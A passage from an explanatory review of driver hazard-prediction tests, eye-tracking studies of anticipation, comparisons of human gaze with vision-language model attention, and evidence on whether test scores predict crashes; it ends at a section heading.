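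*Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* (Wu, Sun and Gu, 2021) matches the three questions to the three levels of the theory. Naming the hazard corresponds to perception, locating it to comprehension, and saying what happens next to projection. The match is loose, because a viewer can locate a pedestrian without understanding what the pedestrian intends to do.

Durso and colleagues have criticised SAGAT for interrupting the task and relying on memory. In the alternative they developed, the task continues while a signal tells the person that a question is waiting, to be accepted when they are ready. The delay before accepting the question indicates workload, and the time taken to answer it indicates awareness. Crundall replies that interruptions matter more in long, complex tasks such as air traffic control than in clips that last less than a minute and were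 about to end anyway. He adds that a hazard someone has just predicted should be fresh in their memory.

Crundall uses the technique but does not commit himself to the theory. Experienced drivers could be better at predicting hazards even if the mind does not work through three separate levels, so their higher scores are not evidence for the theory as a whole.

### Black screen or frozen picture

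In *What happens next?*, Jackson, Chapman and Crundall (2009) showed novice and experienced drivers films of real traffic, stopping each one just before a hazard. The screen then either went black or kept showing the last frame. Experienced drivers made better predictions than novices when the screen went black, but not when the last frame stayed on view. Vogel and colleagues had also found no difference with frozen pictures in 2003.

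The usual explanation is that a frozen picture gives novices time they would not have on the road. They can search it, find the man at the kerb and work out what he is likely to do. If the screen goes black instead, they can rely only on what they had already noticed. If this explanation is right, novices often know what a clue means once they find it, but lack the habit of looking in the right place in time.

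Cutting to a black screen may test only attention, not prediction. In many tests, the film runs until the first few frames of the hazard, so a viewer who happens to be looking at the pedestrian sees his leg move towards the road and has little left to predict. Crundall argues that drivers look at the right place because they have already predicted that something may happen there. This is plausible for the pedestrian behind the turning car, since nobody would look for him without expecting him to reappear, but it is less convincing when the pedestrian is the most conspicuous thing in the scene.

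### How much experience helps

The measured effect of experience varied widely between two of Crundall's experiments. In the first, 15 novices scored 54.1% and 15 experienced drivers scored 77.8%, a gap of 2.5 standard deviations. In the second, 21 novices scored 69.5% and 21 experienced drivers scored 79.9%, a gap of just under one standard deviation. The second gap was smaller even though the groups differed more in experience. They had held licences for an average of 1.8 and 6.4 years, compared with 2.1 and 3.7 years in the first experiment. Chance differences between small groups probably enlarged the first gap, and the choice of clips may also have contributed.

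The experiment with the larger gap also varied the length of the clips. Novices did worse on clips that averaged 44 seconds than on clips that averaged 24, while experienced drivers did about equally well on both. Crundall suggests that experienced drivers predict with less effort because they draw on remembered patterns, though the statistical evidence for a difference between the groups was marginal.

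Drivers were poor judges of their own predictions. In the experiment with 42 drivers, novices were wrong more often than experienced drivers but about as confident. In Crundall's comparison of behavioural and environmental hazards, however, experienced drivers were both more confident and more accurate.

Horswill, Hill and Jackson (2020) took spoken answers and also compared drivers with and without crashes. Raftery and Wundersitz cite their work among the studies that found experienced drivers predict hazards better than novices. They also cite it as evidence that response-time tests can separate the two groups, so it gives no clear reason to prefer prediction tests or response-time tests.

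Wu and colleagues gave both kinds of test to the same drivers from four Chinese cities. The group included 54 novices with up to two years' driving and 47 experienced drivers with at least three years'. Participants watched 35 prediction clips and wrote answers to the three questions, then pressed a button for hazards in 12 other clips. On the 20 prediction clips the researchers kept, experienced drivers averaged 4.65 points out of 6 and novices 3.44. In the response-time test, experienced drivers averaged 1.69 seconds and novices 1.94. Experience accounted for 45% of the variation in prediction scores but only 8% of the variation in response times.

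Age explains part of that 45%. The novices were 19 to 27 years old and the experienced drivers 25 to 45. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and years of education, experience accounted for about 9% of the remaining variation in prediction scores. That effect is still statistically significant, but the groups' ages overlap too little for any calculation to separate the effects of age and experience cleanly. The researchers did not report the same adjustment for response times.

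Novices averaged 1.24 points out of 2 for naming the hazard, 1.32 for locating it and 0.88 for saying what would happen next. Experienced drivers averaged 1.62, 1.63 and 1.40, so their lead was largest on prediction. People with higher prediction scores tended to respond faster in the other test, but the correlation was only 0.32 in size. The two formats evidently measure overlapping but largely different things.

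### Comparing the formats on the same hazards

The two studies that used the same hazards in both formats reached different results. *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* used filmed clips, and Crundall and colleagues used computer animation.

| | Filmed clips | Computer animation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 153 for each format, from three countries | 60 for each format, in Britain |
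| Hazards | 30 | 10 |
| Form of the predictions | Typed answers | Multiple choice |
| Effect of experience on response-time scores | None found | Experienced drivers better |
| Effect of experience on prediction scores | 50% correct, against 41% for inexperienced drivers | Experienced drivers better, but by a smaller margin than for response times |

In the filmed response-time test, British novices responded to 87.2% of the hazards in the British clips and experienced British drivers to 85.0%. The experienced drivers were expected to respond to more, and the difference ran slightly the other way, so low statistical power is not an obvious explanation for the missing effect. The groups were also different enough in experience to show an effect. The experienced drivers had held a licence for ten years on average and drove nearly 12,000 miles a year, well above the required minimum of one year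 and 600 miles in the past year. The inexperienced drivers averaged 63 miles.

Bad clips don't fully explain this either. The groups scored differently on the same clips in the prediction test, so the clips must have contained clues that experienced drivers could use.

The problem may lie in how the presses were scored. The scoring window opened only when the hazard had begun, for instance when a pedestrian stepped off the kerb. A driver who pressed while the pedestrian was still on the pavement, and did not press again, got no credit for anticipating her. The windows stayed open for more than five seconds on average, and the scenes often contained several other possible hazards, so some presses probably counted by luck. People who pressed more often overall were credited with slightly more of the hazards. But Crundall and colleagues' test worked even though it also timed responses to hazards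 that had already appeared, so late windows alone cannot explain the difference in results. Cleaner animated scenes, with fewer distractions to press for, may have helped their test.

Multiple choice may have reduced the effect of experience on predictions in the animated test, because people who know less gain more from lucky guesses. Crundall and colleagues suggest a hybrid test that would use each format for the hazards it suits. They also report that people who played more driving video games tended to do worse on the response-time version, but they found no such link for predictions.

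Neither study shows which format is better in general. The argument for prediction tests depends more on their answers being easier to interpret than on a consistently larger gap between novices and experienced drivers.

### Differences between countries

The drivers in *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* came from China, Spain and Britain, where the World Health Organization estimated annual road deaths at 18.8, 3.7 and 2.9 per 100,000 people. In the response-time test, British drivers responded to 85.4% of hazards, Spanish drivers to 80.3% and Chinese drivers to 70.1%. Chinese drivers also pressed least often outside the scoring windows, at 0.94 times a minute compared with 1.45 for Spanish drivers and 1.59 for British drivers, and gave the clips the lowest danger ratings.

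The researchers think Chinese drivers have a higher threshold for calling something a hazard because people who meet hazards every day come to see them as normal. British drivers may also have been faster because learners in Britain practise for a similar test.

Predictions did not differ significantly by nationality, but drivers generally predicted better when the clips came from their own country. The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude from the first result that the prediction test is "culturally agnostic". A driver who knows that cars in a city often overtake through the bus lane has a reason to watch the mirror there. Someone who took a prediction test filmed abroad would probably be at a disadvantage, even if the question were perfectly translated.

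Earlier work with Malaysian and British drivers gave a similarly mixed result. The response-time version had shown no effect of experience. Lim, Sheppard and Crundall (2014) turned the same clips into a prediction test in *A predictive hazard perception paradigm differentiates driving experience cross-culturally*. Experienced drivers of both nationalities did better than novices, but only on the clips filmed in Britain. Many of the hazards in Malaysia were motorcycles that overtook and cut in, and the single forward-facing camera showed nothing that would let a viewer predict them. For the later study in China, Spain and Britain, the researchers added three rear-facing cameras and showed their footage in the mirrors of a drawn car interior, so that viewers could see an overtaking vehicle approach.

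### Choosing where to cut the film

The film has to stop after there is enough evidence to make a prediction but before everyone can see the hazard. Crundall cut the same clips at three points. Drivers scored 88.1% when the clips ran until just before the hazard, 79.1% when they stopped about 0.8 seconds earlier, and 56.9% when they stopped about 1.2 seconds earlier. Experienced drivers outscored less experienced ones at all three points, so they were evidently using clues that appeared more than a second before the hazard.

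Ventsislavova and Crundall repeated the exercise with 61 people and 15 new clips. Scores were 72.3% when the clips stopped at the latest point, 50.7% about 0.6 seconds earlier and 28.6% about 1.2 seconds earlier. Cutting 1.2 seconds from the end lowered scores by 44 percentage points, compared with 31 in Crundall's experiment. The drop was probably larger because the clues in the new clips appeared later. At the earliest cut-off, for example, a pedestrian might still be walking parallel to the road, with no sign that he meant to cross.

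Test builders therefore have to choose the cut-off separately for each clip. They need to find the moment when the useful clue appears and check with a pilot group that some people, but not all, can predict what follows. In the new clips, novices and experienced drivers seemed to differ less at the earliest cut-off, as expected when everyone is close to guessing, but the study was too small to confirm this.

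### Multiple choice and guessing

Marking typed answers takes too long for a national driving test. Multiple choice is much quicker to mark, but the wrong options must be believable. If three of the four options are silly, a viewer can find the right one without having watched the road.

Ventsislavova and Crundall took their wrong options from the most common mistakes in the typed answers, so people had already found each one plausible. They then tested 51 other people. Separately, they compared 20 people who had typed their answers with 20 similar drivers who had chosen from a list. Experienced drivers outscored novices by about the same amount in both formats.

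A person who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. If someone knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected share correct is

*p = k + (1 − k)/4*

Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

*k = (p − 0.25)/0.75*

A score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. Applied to the averages for the 51 people, the correction lowers every score but widens the gaps:

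| Drivers | Correct answers | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 71.7% | 62.3% |
| Novices | 79.3% | 72.4% |
| Experienced, under six years | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Experienced, over six years | 89.5% | 86.0% |

The most experienced group averaged 16 years of driving and the next most experienced group averaged three, but the two groups scored almost the same. Either the skill levels off early or the clips were too easy to show further improvement.

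The correction is accurate only if people who don't know the answer choose evenly among all four options. If a viewer can dismiss two options as absurd, the chance of a lucky guess is one in two, and the same 70% corresponds to only 40%. Very tempting wrong options can pull an uninformed viewer's score below 25%, in which case the formula subtracts too much. The correction doesn't change the ranking of people who took the same test, so it is mainly useful for comparing scores from tests with different numbers of options, or for judging how far a score is above chance.

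### Predicting hazards from an e-scooter

*Assessing hazard prediction and risk calibration skills* (Ventsislavova, Harrison and Baguley, 2025) adapted the format for electric scooters. A rider filmed real journeys around Nottingham with a helmet camera, and the researchers chose 12 clips. In one, a van overtakes closely and signals that it is about to move into the rider's path. The clip stops after one flash of the indicator.

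The researchers took their wrong options from ten people's written answers and tried the test on nine others. Three clips had problems. On two of them, nearly everyone who answered wrongly chose the same option, which suggested that the other wrong options were not believable. On the third, most people chose a wrong option because it closely resembled the right one. The researchers rewrote the options before the main study.

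The 187 riders in that study answered 48.7% of the questions correctly, or about 32% after correction for guessing. Neither the number of months they had been riding nor how often they rode made a significant difference. Daily riders scored 50.6%, and people who rode about once a year scored 50.5%.

The researchers suggest that scooter trips are too short to teach riders much about hazards. Many riders may also have already learned to read traffic as drivers or cyclists, which would hide any effect of time on a scooter. Or the test may have been too blunt to detect differences that a longer one might reveal. In the researchers' statistical model, the spread in ability between riders was 0.28, compared with 0.80 between the drivers in the prediction test in China, Spain and Britain. The test also had only 12 questions, so somebody who guessed every time would have about a one in 18 chance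 of getting at least half of them right.

### Predicting hazards from an emergency vehicle

Drivers of emergency vehicles have to anticipate other people's mistakes while their own sirens and flashing lights change how those people behave. In *Creating a hazard-based training and assessment tool for emergency response drivers*, Kroll, Mackenzie and colleagues filmed training runs with the lights on. The hazards came from road users who had not noticed the emergency vehicle, or who noticed it and chose badly while trying to get out of its way.

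The first version was a single 15-minute film with 13 hazards. Viewers pressed a button when they saw a hazard, and at intervals the film paused for multiple-choice questions about what would happen next or what the viewer would do. Twenty fire service drivers answered more questions correctly than 20 ordinary drivers, but their advantage in response times was not statistically significant. The fire service drivers were also older, at 45 on average against 31, and had been driving for more than twice as long, so their better answers may not be due to emergency training.

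The researchers then made a test for each of four English counties and gave each driver the test from their own county and one from another. This time, emergency drivers did better than ordinary drivers on both the questions and the timed responses. Knowing the area made no difference, so a fire service could use a test filmed in another part of the country.

Kroll and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Crundall and Kroll (2018), which used films shot from fire engines to compare novice, low-risk and high-risk fire-engine drivers. Button-press response times did not distinguish the three groups, but in the prediction version of the test, the low-risk drivers were more accurate than the high-risk ones.

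## What eye tracking shows about anticipation

An eye tracker records many times a second where a viewer is looking, including before they press a button or make a prediction. If the man with the phone walks along the pavement for five seconds before he steps out, the recording shows whether the viewer looked at him in that time, how soon and for how long. Gaze is therefore a fairly direct record of how the viewer searched the scene, but a poorer guide to what they understood.

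### From eye movements to scores

The eyes move in quick jumps, called saccades, and rest on one spot between jumps, which is called a fixation. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so they have to keep moving their eyes to inspect a street. In *Pilot Study on Gaze Characteristics of Older Drivers While Watching Driving Movies*, Kawabata, Nakajima and colleagues (2024) sampled gaze 60 times a second. They classified eye movement of 30 degrees a second or less as a fixation and anything faster as a saccade.

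The researcher then marks regions of interest, the parts of the picture that matter for the hazard. Kawabata and colleagues asked ten middle-aged drivers, none with a crash or violation in the past three years, to watch the films and point out whatever needed close attention. A place became a region if at least seven of the ten pointed it out. This gave 39 regions across ten films of 25 seconds each. Each region lasted from the moment the hazard came into view until the car had passed it, 7.9 seconds on average.

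Suppose the region is the man on the pavement, and it counts for the five seconds before he steps out. An invented viewer might produce these scores:

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the viewer looked at the precursor | At least one fixation in the region before the hazard appears | Yes |
| Time to first fixation | Time from the start of the region to the first fixation in it | 1.2 s |
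| Share of time | Total fixation time in the region, divided by the time it counts for | 1.5 s out of 5 s, or 30% |
| Fixation duration | Average length of a fixation | 0.3 s |
| Horizontal spread of search | Standard deviation of the fixations' left-to-right positions | 7.1° |

The last figure comes from fixations at 10 and 5 degrees to the left, straight ahead, and 5 and 10 degrees to the right. Fixations at one-degree steps from 2 degrees left to 2 degrees right would have a spread of 1.4 degrees. Spread measures how widely a viewer tends to search, but a viewer who searches widely can still miss the man. Whether the viewer looked at the precursor in time is a closer measure of anticipation.

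### How widely drivers search

In 1998 Crundall and Underwood tracked the eyes of 16 new drivers and 16 experienced ones on real roads. Robbins and Chapman report in *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience?* that the new drivers had been driving for two months on average and the experienced drivers for nine years. The two groups differed most on a dual carriageway, a divided main road where traffic joins from the side and changes lanes. There, the experienced drivers searched the road more widely than the new drivers.

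New drivers may search the road narrowly because they are busy controlling the car, or because they don't know what tends to happen on that kind of road. In *Visual search while driving*, Underwood, Chapman and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by showing films of several kinds of road to 16 novices and 16 experienced drivers, who didn't have to steer. The novices still searched narrowly, according to one of the researchers, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Experienced drivers perceive the road differently* (2008). This favours the explanation that novices lack knowledge of the road. An experiment by Theeuwes also favours it. When experienced drivers searched films of junctions for a blue traffic sign, they looked first where such signs usually stand.

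Robbins and Chapman pooled eight studies of horizontal spread and found that experienced drivers searched more widely than novices, by between 0.3 and 2.1 standard deviations. The true gap is probably towards the lower end, because seven other studies had not published the figures needed for pooling, and six of these, with 121 novices and 118 experienced drivers, had found no significant difference. In the pooled data, the gap was significant when people drove a car or a simulator, but not when they only watched pictures or film. This could mean that workload matters after all, but the difference between the two kinds of study was not itself significant.

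Fixation durations are harder to interpret. In theory, experienced drivers should have shorter fixations because they take in each thing faster. The eight studies that Robbins and Chapman pooled showed no significant overall difference between experienced and novice drivers, although novices did fixate for longer in the studies where they had to drive. But the University of Nottingham's *Current Research* reports that danger also lengthens fixations and narrows search. A long look at the man with the phone may therefore come from a novice who is slow to make sense of him or from an expert who has decided to watch him.

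### Looking for a hazard that never appears

*The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age* (Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues, 2003) measured anticipation more directly. Its 72 participants were 24 novices aged 16 or 17 with no more than six months' experience, 24 experienced drivers aged 19 to 29, and 24 experienced drivers aged 60 to 75. They drove a simulator built around a real car, with screens covering 150 degrees of view. The route passed places where a pedestrian or car could be hidden, such as behind a truck parked just before a pedestrian crossing. The researchers recorded whether each driver looked at the edge from which the pedestrian or car might emerge.

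Nothing ever came out from behind the trucks, because the researchers feared that drivers would become unusually watchful if something did. So a glance at the edge of a truck can't have been a reaction to a hazard that had already appeared.

| Where the danger could be | Novices, 16–17 | Experienced, 19–29 | Experienced, 60–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of a truck parked before a crossing | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
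| Beyond a truck waiting in the left-turn lane | 4.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Behind an oncoming truck, as the driver turned left | 13.6% | 35.0% | 70.0% |

The samples are small. The percentages for the parked truck correspond to about 2, 6 and 12 drivers out of 21, and the gap between the novices and the younger experienced drivers was not significant in any of these scenes alone. The case for a difference rests on the novices doing worst on all seven measures that Pradhan and colleagues reported, two of which were about stopping in the right place. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen once in 128 tries. But the same drivers produced all seven results, so the comparisons are not fully independent.

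The oldest group looked at the danger points most often, but had about the same rate of fatal crashes as drivers in their early twenties. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that these drivers look more carefully to make up for poorer sight and slower reactions. Kawabata and colleagues, however, showed film to 16 drivers in their seventies and 11 in their thirties and forties. At several hazards, fewer of the older drivers looked, or they looked later. The two studies used different comparison groups and tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

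In their 2012 simulator study, Crundall and colleagues sorted the hazards by structure before testing any drivers. Learners took longer than more experienced drivers to fixate on the hazards, and they tended to miss those that the surroundings obscured. Together, these findings fit the result with the parked truck, in that inexperienced drivers are slow to look at places where a hazard could appear but isn't visible yet.

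A more recent experiment shows how little where people look can reveal about what they predict. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 licensed drivers as they watched 100 traffic videos, half of which led up to an accident. They cut each video into five overlapping two-second clips. In the accident videos, the earliest clip began 6.5 seconds before the accident and the latest ended half a second before it. After each clip, the drivers said whether an accident was about to happen.

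The drivers' F1 score, which accounts for both missed accidents and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.46 on the earliest clips to 0.88 on the latest. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, rose from 0.13 to 0.77. But the correlation between their gaze maps stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 in the accident videos, so they were evidently looking at similar places even when they disagreed about what would happen. The procedure may have made their gaze more alike than it would be on the road, because every clip was short and began with a cross in the middle of the screen.

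### Looking without seeing

A driver can look straight at something and still fail to act on it. University of Nottingham researchers use the name "Saw but Forgot" for errors that seem to happen even after a driver has looked directly at an oncoming vehicle. An eye tracker would record that look the same way as one the driver acted on.

People can also notice things without looking directly at them. Crundall (1999), in *Driving experience and the acquisition of visual information*, had people watch hazard perception clips and press a button whenever a light appeared away from the centre of their gaze. More experienced drivers had more attention to spare for these lights. When a hazard appeared, everyone got worse at noticing the lights. The experienced drivers' attention recovered within a split second, while the learners' stayed impaired for more than two seconds. A learner who has just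 spotted one hazard may therefore struggle to notice another at the edge of view.

That difference would not show up in a record of fixations. Crundall had earlier tracked people's eyes as they watched the same clips and found very few differences between more and less experienced drivers. Pradhan and colleagues accept that people can look at one thing while attending to another, but argue that the eyes usually follow when something at the edge of view catches a person's attention. They think it very unlikely that a driver would recognize a danger point and never fixate it. Their argument is reasonable for a parked truck that stays in view for several seconds, but weaker for brief events. The researchers who filmed drivers at Nordic roundabouts acknowledged that a driver who did not turn to look might still have detected the cyclist.

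The results also depend on how the analyst chooses and draws the regions. If Kawabata and colleagues had required nine of their ten drivers to agree instead of seven, they would probably have had fewer and more obvious regions. A region drawn tightly round the man with the phone excludes a glance that lands just beside him, even though the viewer could still see him, while a larger region includes glances at the shop behind him. Some gaze data are also unusable. Pradhan and colleagues dropped two of their 16 scenarios because the tracker could not locate gaze accurately while the driver's head was moving.

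### What gaze adds to a response time

Gaze data let researchers divide a response time into the time before the first fixation and the time after. Suppose two viewers both press three seconds after the man comes into view. The first looks at him after 2.6 seconds and presses 0.4 seconds later, while the second looks at him after 0.6 seconds and presses 2.4 seconds later. The British test would give them the same points, but the first viewer needs to search better, and the second needs to recognize the danger sooner or respond on less evidence.

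Dividing the response time at the first fixation helps to explain the earlier finding that some novices spot hazards as soon as experienced drivers do but respond later. This requires recording both button presses and eye movements from the same person, as Borowsky, Shinar and Oron-Gilad did with 56 drivers in *Age, Skill, and Hazard Perception in Driving*. Even then, the time after the first fixation includes both predicting what the man will do and judging how dangerous he is.

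The evidence that connects these gaze measures with crashes is indirect. British police recorded "failed to look properly" as a factor in 39% of reported crashes in 2017, according to Robbins and Chapman, but an officer who arrives afterwards cannot tell a driver who never looked from one who looked and did not see. The experiments mostly compare novices with experienced drivers. Novices crash more often, but that does not establish that the novices who look in the wrong places are the ones who crash. The truck experiment gives a reason not to assume so, because its oldest drivers looked much more than the younger experienced drivers but did not have fewer fatal crashes.

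### Comparing human gaze with AI models

A fixation is a physical event that happens at a particular moment and determines what the person can see clearly. A vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and outputs text, usually receives the whole picture at once, so nothing has to move to bring the pavement into view. Researchers who want to compare the model's "attention" with human gaze therefore have to construct a substitute for fixations. They can prompt the model to list the regions that matter, read out the internal weights that control how strongly each part of the picture feeds into later calculations, or calculate how sensitive the answer is to each pixel. These methods can give different results for the same model and picture.

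In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) compared where people looked with the regions that models listed. Ten students looked at 33 still pictures of streets, corridors and other everyday places for ten seconds each. The researchers then gave the pictures to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and asked it for 20 to 25 points with a weight for each. They blurred these points into a heat map, which had an average correlation of 0.52 with the students' gaze. Of three other models, Gemini Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.57, and Claude the lowest, at 0.43.

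These figures are weak evidence about hazard perception. The students expected to be asked which pictures they liked most and least, so they were not looking for danger. The models' task was to predict where people would look, not to find risks, and the prompt included instructions to give high weights to faces, people, vehicles and hazards and to favour the centre slightly. People tend to look near the middle of a picture, so predicting the centre every time would probably beat chance too, but Wang and Vallejo did not report that comparison. Their results show that the models can roughly predict human gaze when given some hints.

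In a more revealing test, Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two models where they would look in 4,887 everyday scenes, either to find a particular object or to remember the scene. Ten people had done each task with the same pictures. In about half the scenes the object was absent, so anyone searching for it had to look where it might be, much as a driver has to watch the places where a child might appear.

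In those scenes, the search points from one model, Qwen3-VL, correlated at 0.45 with the fixations of people who were searching, but at only 0.19 with those of people memorizing the scene. The other model, Gemma 4, showed the same pattern. Both models can therefore predict, to some extent, where unseen things are likely to be. But the instructions named the object, whereas a driver approaching a parked van has to think of a child without being told to.

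In the search task, however, Zhang found that the order in which the models listed their points matched the order of human fixations hardly better than a random order did. Maps built from the models' internal weights matched human gaze less well than the stated points did. The points are better understood as an answer about where to look than as a record of how the model processed the picture.

Ryu and Wallraven used pixel sensitivity to compare models with their 30 drivers. If *x* is the value of a pixel and *f* is the strength of the model's answer, the pixel's score is

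*x × ∂f/∂x*

The second term is how much the answer would change if the pixel changed slightly. The researchers could do this only for models whose internal workings were open to them. They added up the scores within seven categories, such as vehicles, people, buildings and sky, adjusted for area, and ranked the categories. They then ranked the same categories by human gaze and compared the two rankings. Seven categories make 21 pairs, and if *C* pairs are in the same order in both rankings and *D* are in the opposite order, the agreement is

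*τ = (C − D)/21*

With 17 pairs in the same order and four reversed, *τ* is 0.62.

InternVL-3, the most accurate of the open models, agreed with the drivers about where to look less than the drivers agreed with one another, and the gap stayed about the same as the accident approached. The models also predicted the accidents less accurately than people did in the later clips, but there is little evidence that this was because they attended to the wrong things. In the accident videos, agreement with human gaze was not significantly higher on the clips that the model judged well. It was higher in only one of six comparisons, which involved ordinary driving and a prompt that told the model what to pay attention to.

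The categories are also too coarse to show whether a model noticed the same precursor as the drivers. If the model's answer depended on a woman waiting at a bus stop, while the drivers were all watching the man with the phone, both would count as attention to people. The rankings could match perfectly even though the model had missed the precursor.

### Removing the precursor

A more direct test of whether a model uses a clue is to remove the clue and see whether the model's answer changes. In the clip of the man with the phone, an editor could remove the phone and raise his head so that he is watching the traffic, and change nothing else. If the model relied on his inattention, it should now rate him as less likely to step out. Wang and Vallejo recommend a similar test for future work, using neutral and risky versions of the same scene.

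Any edit may disturb a model, so the test needs a control, such as a change of similar size to a shop sign. If *p* is the probability the model gives that the man will step out, the effect of the precursor is

*effect = p(sign edited) − p(precursor edited)*

Suppose the model gives 80% for the original clip, 76% after the change to the sign and 35% after the change to the man. The effect is the difference between the two changed clips, 41 percentage points. If the model answers only yes or no, researchers can ask the question many times and use the share of "yes" answers. A model that predicts danger in every street would get the original clip right, but its answer would hardly change when the clue was removed.

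To remove the clue, it is better to change only the man's head and phone than to cover or delete him. A grey box is easy to add, but it looks unlike anything on a real road and could itself be hiding someone. Deleting the man removes the potential hazard along with the clue. Changing only the head and phone is easier in computer-generated clips, because the designer can render the same scene with and without the clue. For a latent hazard, the designer could replace the van with a car too low to hide a child.

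A model may use a clue even if removing that clue leaves its answer unchanged. For example, a model might predict that the man will step out if it detects either the phone or his drift towards the kerb. If only one is removed, the other still produces the same answer, so the editor would have to remove each clue separately and then both together. Pixel sensitivity can miss the clues for a similar reason, because a small change to either one may not affect an answer that is already certain. Researchers can also add the clue to a harmless scene and check whether the model predicts more danger.

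A large effect shows that the model uses the clue, but not that it gives the clue the right weight. To check the weight, researchers should also show the edited clips to experienced drivers, with different drivers watching each version. If the drivers still give the man a 50% chance of stepping out because he is drifting towards the road, a model that drops to 5% has relied too much on the phone. Psychologists already run a rough version of this test on people by stopping a film before the last clues appear.

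Ryu and Wallraven tried the reverse, emphasizing the parts of the picture that people had looked at. This improved the open models' predictions by around 4% and the closed models' by less than 1%. Either the models were already using those parts, or they could not interpret the clues there. Removing the clues would help to tell which, because it should change a model's answers only if the model had been using them.

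## Do test scores predict who will crash?

People with low scores on a hazard perception test crash slightly more often than people with high scores, but most low scorers do not crash. To find out whether a test predicts crashes, researchers have to compare people's scores with their crashes, which usually takes thousands of drivers and at least a year. Showing that experienced drivers outscore novices is not enough, since most of NFER's tests separated those groups but showed no association with accidents.

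### Before and after the British test

Britain added hazard perception to its theory test partway through a six-year study of new drivers. *Cohort study of learner and novice drivers II*, by Wells and Baughan, describes the plan to contact 8,000 driving test candidates every three months from November 2001, then send questionnaires at 6, 12, 24 and 36 months to those who passed. Wells and colleagues published the results in 2008 as the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*. The sample began with 42,851 learners. More than 10,000 new drivers took part at six months and just under 2,000 at three years.

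The timing allowed two comparisons. Wells and colleagues compared people who got their licences before the hazard perception test began with people who had to pass it. Separately, among those who took the test, they compared high scorers with low scorers. According to Raftery and Wundersitz, they adjusted for age, sex, experience and amount of driving. They counted the accidents that drivers reported on public roads, leaving out low-speed manoeuvres, and then counted only those for which the driver accepted some blame. Helman, Grayson and Parkes (2010), in *How can we produce safer new drivers?*, reproduce the results:

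| Comparison | Accidents counted | Estimated reduction | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed after the test began, compared with before | All | 11.3% | 0.3% |
| Licensed after the test began, compared with before | Driver accepted some blame | 17.4% | 3% |
| Scored 63 or more, compared with about 41 | All | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| Scored 63 or more, compared with about 41 | Driver accepted some blame | 15.6% | 4.5% |

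Later reviews give very different figures for this study. Kroll and colleagues give the effect of introducing the test as 11.3%, which is the best estimate for all the accidents counted. Raftery and Wundersitz give it as 3%, which is the lower bound for accidents for which drivers accepted some blame. The estimate for those accidents was 17.4%. Raftery and Wundersitz also use a lower bound, 4.5%, for the difference between high and low scorers, so their remark that the effect looks "somewhat small" is based on the most pessimistic figures.

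The estimates are still very uncertain. The bounds in the table are one-sided, with a 5% chance of error in one direction, whereas most studies report a two-sided interval, with 2.5% at each end. If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the two-sided interval for the 11.3% reduction would run from a reduction of about 23% to an increase of about 2%. The evidence therefore favours a benefit but does not rule out no effect.

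Officials have been less cautious. *Hazard perception test wins road safety awards*, a 2014 announcement by DVSA, the British licensing agency, reports an 11% reduction in collisions, "potentially saving hundreds of lives every year". The study is not evidence about deaths, because it counted only accidents that new drivers survived and reported in a questionnaire. Horswill, an Australian psychologist who works on these tests, converted the 11.3% into 8,535 fewer damage-only collisions and 1,076 fewer injury collisions a year, worth nearly £90 million. At the lower bound of 0.3%, the same calculation gives about 250 fewer collisions a year.

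The difference between high and low scorers shows how well the test predicts accidents, while the difference between drivers licensed before and after the test began estimates what the policy achieved, including any extra practice that learners did to pass. Nobody assigned drivers to these groups at random, so other changes over the same years could have contributed, and the Department for Transport warns that the associations in the study are not necessarily causal. About half the people who received the first questionnaire replied, and 63% of respondents were women.

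### Licence tests in Australia

In New South Wales, Ivers, Stevenson and colleagues (2011) used official records instead of drivers' memories. They linked questionnaires from 20,822 first-year drivers aged 17 to 24 to records of test attempts and police reports of crashes. After adjusting for social background, behaviour and how the drivers had learned to drive, they found that those who failed the hazard perception test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95% interval 1.27 to 2.63).

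Raftery and Wundersitz think this study probably gives the best estimate, because both the test results and the crashes came from official records. They also note that the test distinguished safer from less safe drivers only after a second failure. But failing the practical driving test at least four times was associated with almost the same increase in risk (1.79 times). Repeated failure on either test may partly reflect something other than hazard perception. Raftery and Wundersitz suggest that people who keep failing may have difficulty with the language or a taste for risk.

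Ivers and colleagues found that the hazard perception test was linked to 2.5 times the crash risk in men, but to no increase in women. The increase linked to the practical test was particularly high in women, at 2.10 times. No obvious theory predicts both results, so it would be unwise to conclude that hazard perception matters only for men. The estimate for drivers from rural and remote areas was higher still, at 5.53 times, but its interval ran from 1.63 to 18.71.

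Queensland introduced its test in 2008 for people who were already driving on provisional licences, so researchers can also study crashes among people who do badly. For *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* (2015), Horswill, Hill and Wetton asked drivers for their scores and previous crashes, then asked about crashes again a year later. They counted "active" crashes, in which the driver's car was moving but not parking or reversing.

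Drivers who scored below a pass mark that the researchers derived from the data were 25% more likely to crash in the year after the test (interval 6% to 48%). They were also 17% more likely to have crashed before it. Both figures allow for age, sex and amount of driving. The later crashes are the better evidence, because an earlier crash could have made a driver more watchful by the time of the test. Raftery and Wundersitz report that each extra second of response time went with 21% more crashes in the following year, a result that does not depend on any pass mark.

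The 25% compares drivers on either side of the researchers' own pass mark, not the official one. *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training and driving test?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, instead describes it as the extra risk of people who failed the licensing test. In Queensland these people had to spend another year without driving after dark or carrying friends, so a higher crash rate despite the restrictions would be striking. But some of the drivers in the worse group may have passed the official test and had no such restrictions.

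### Deriving a pass mark from crashes
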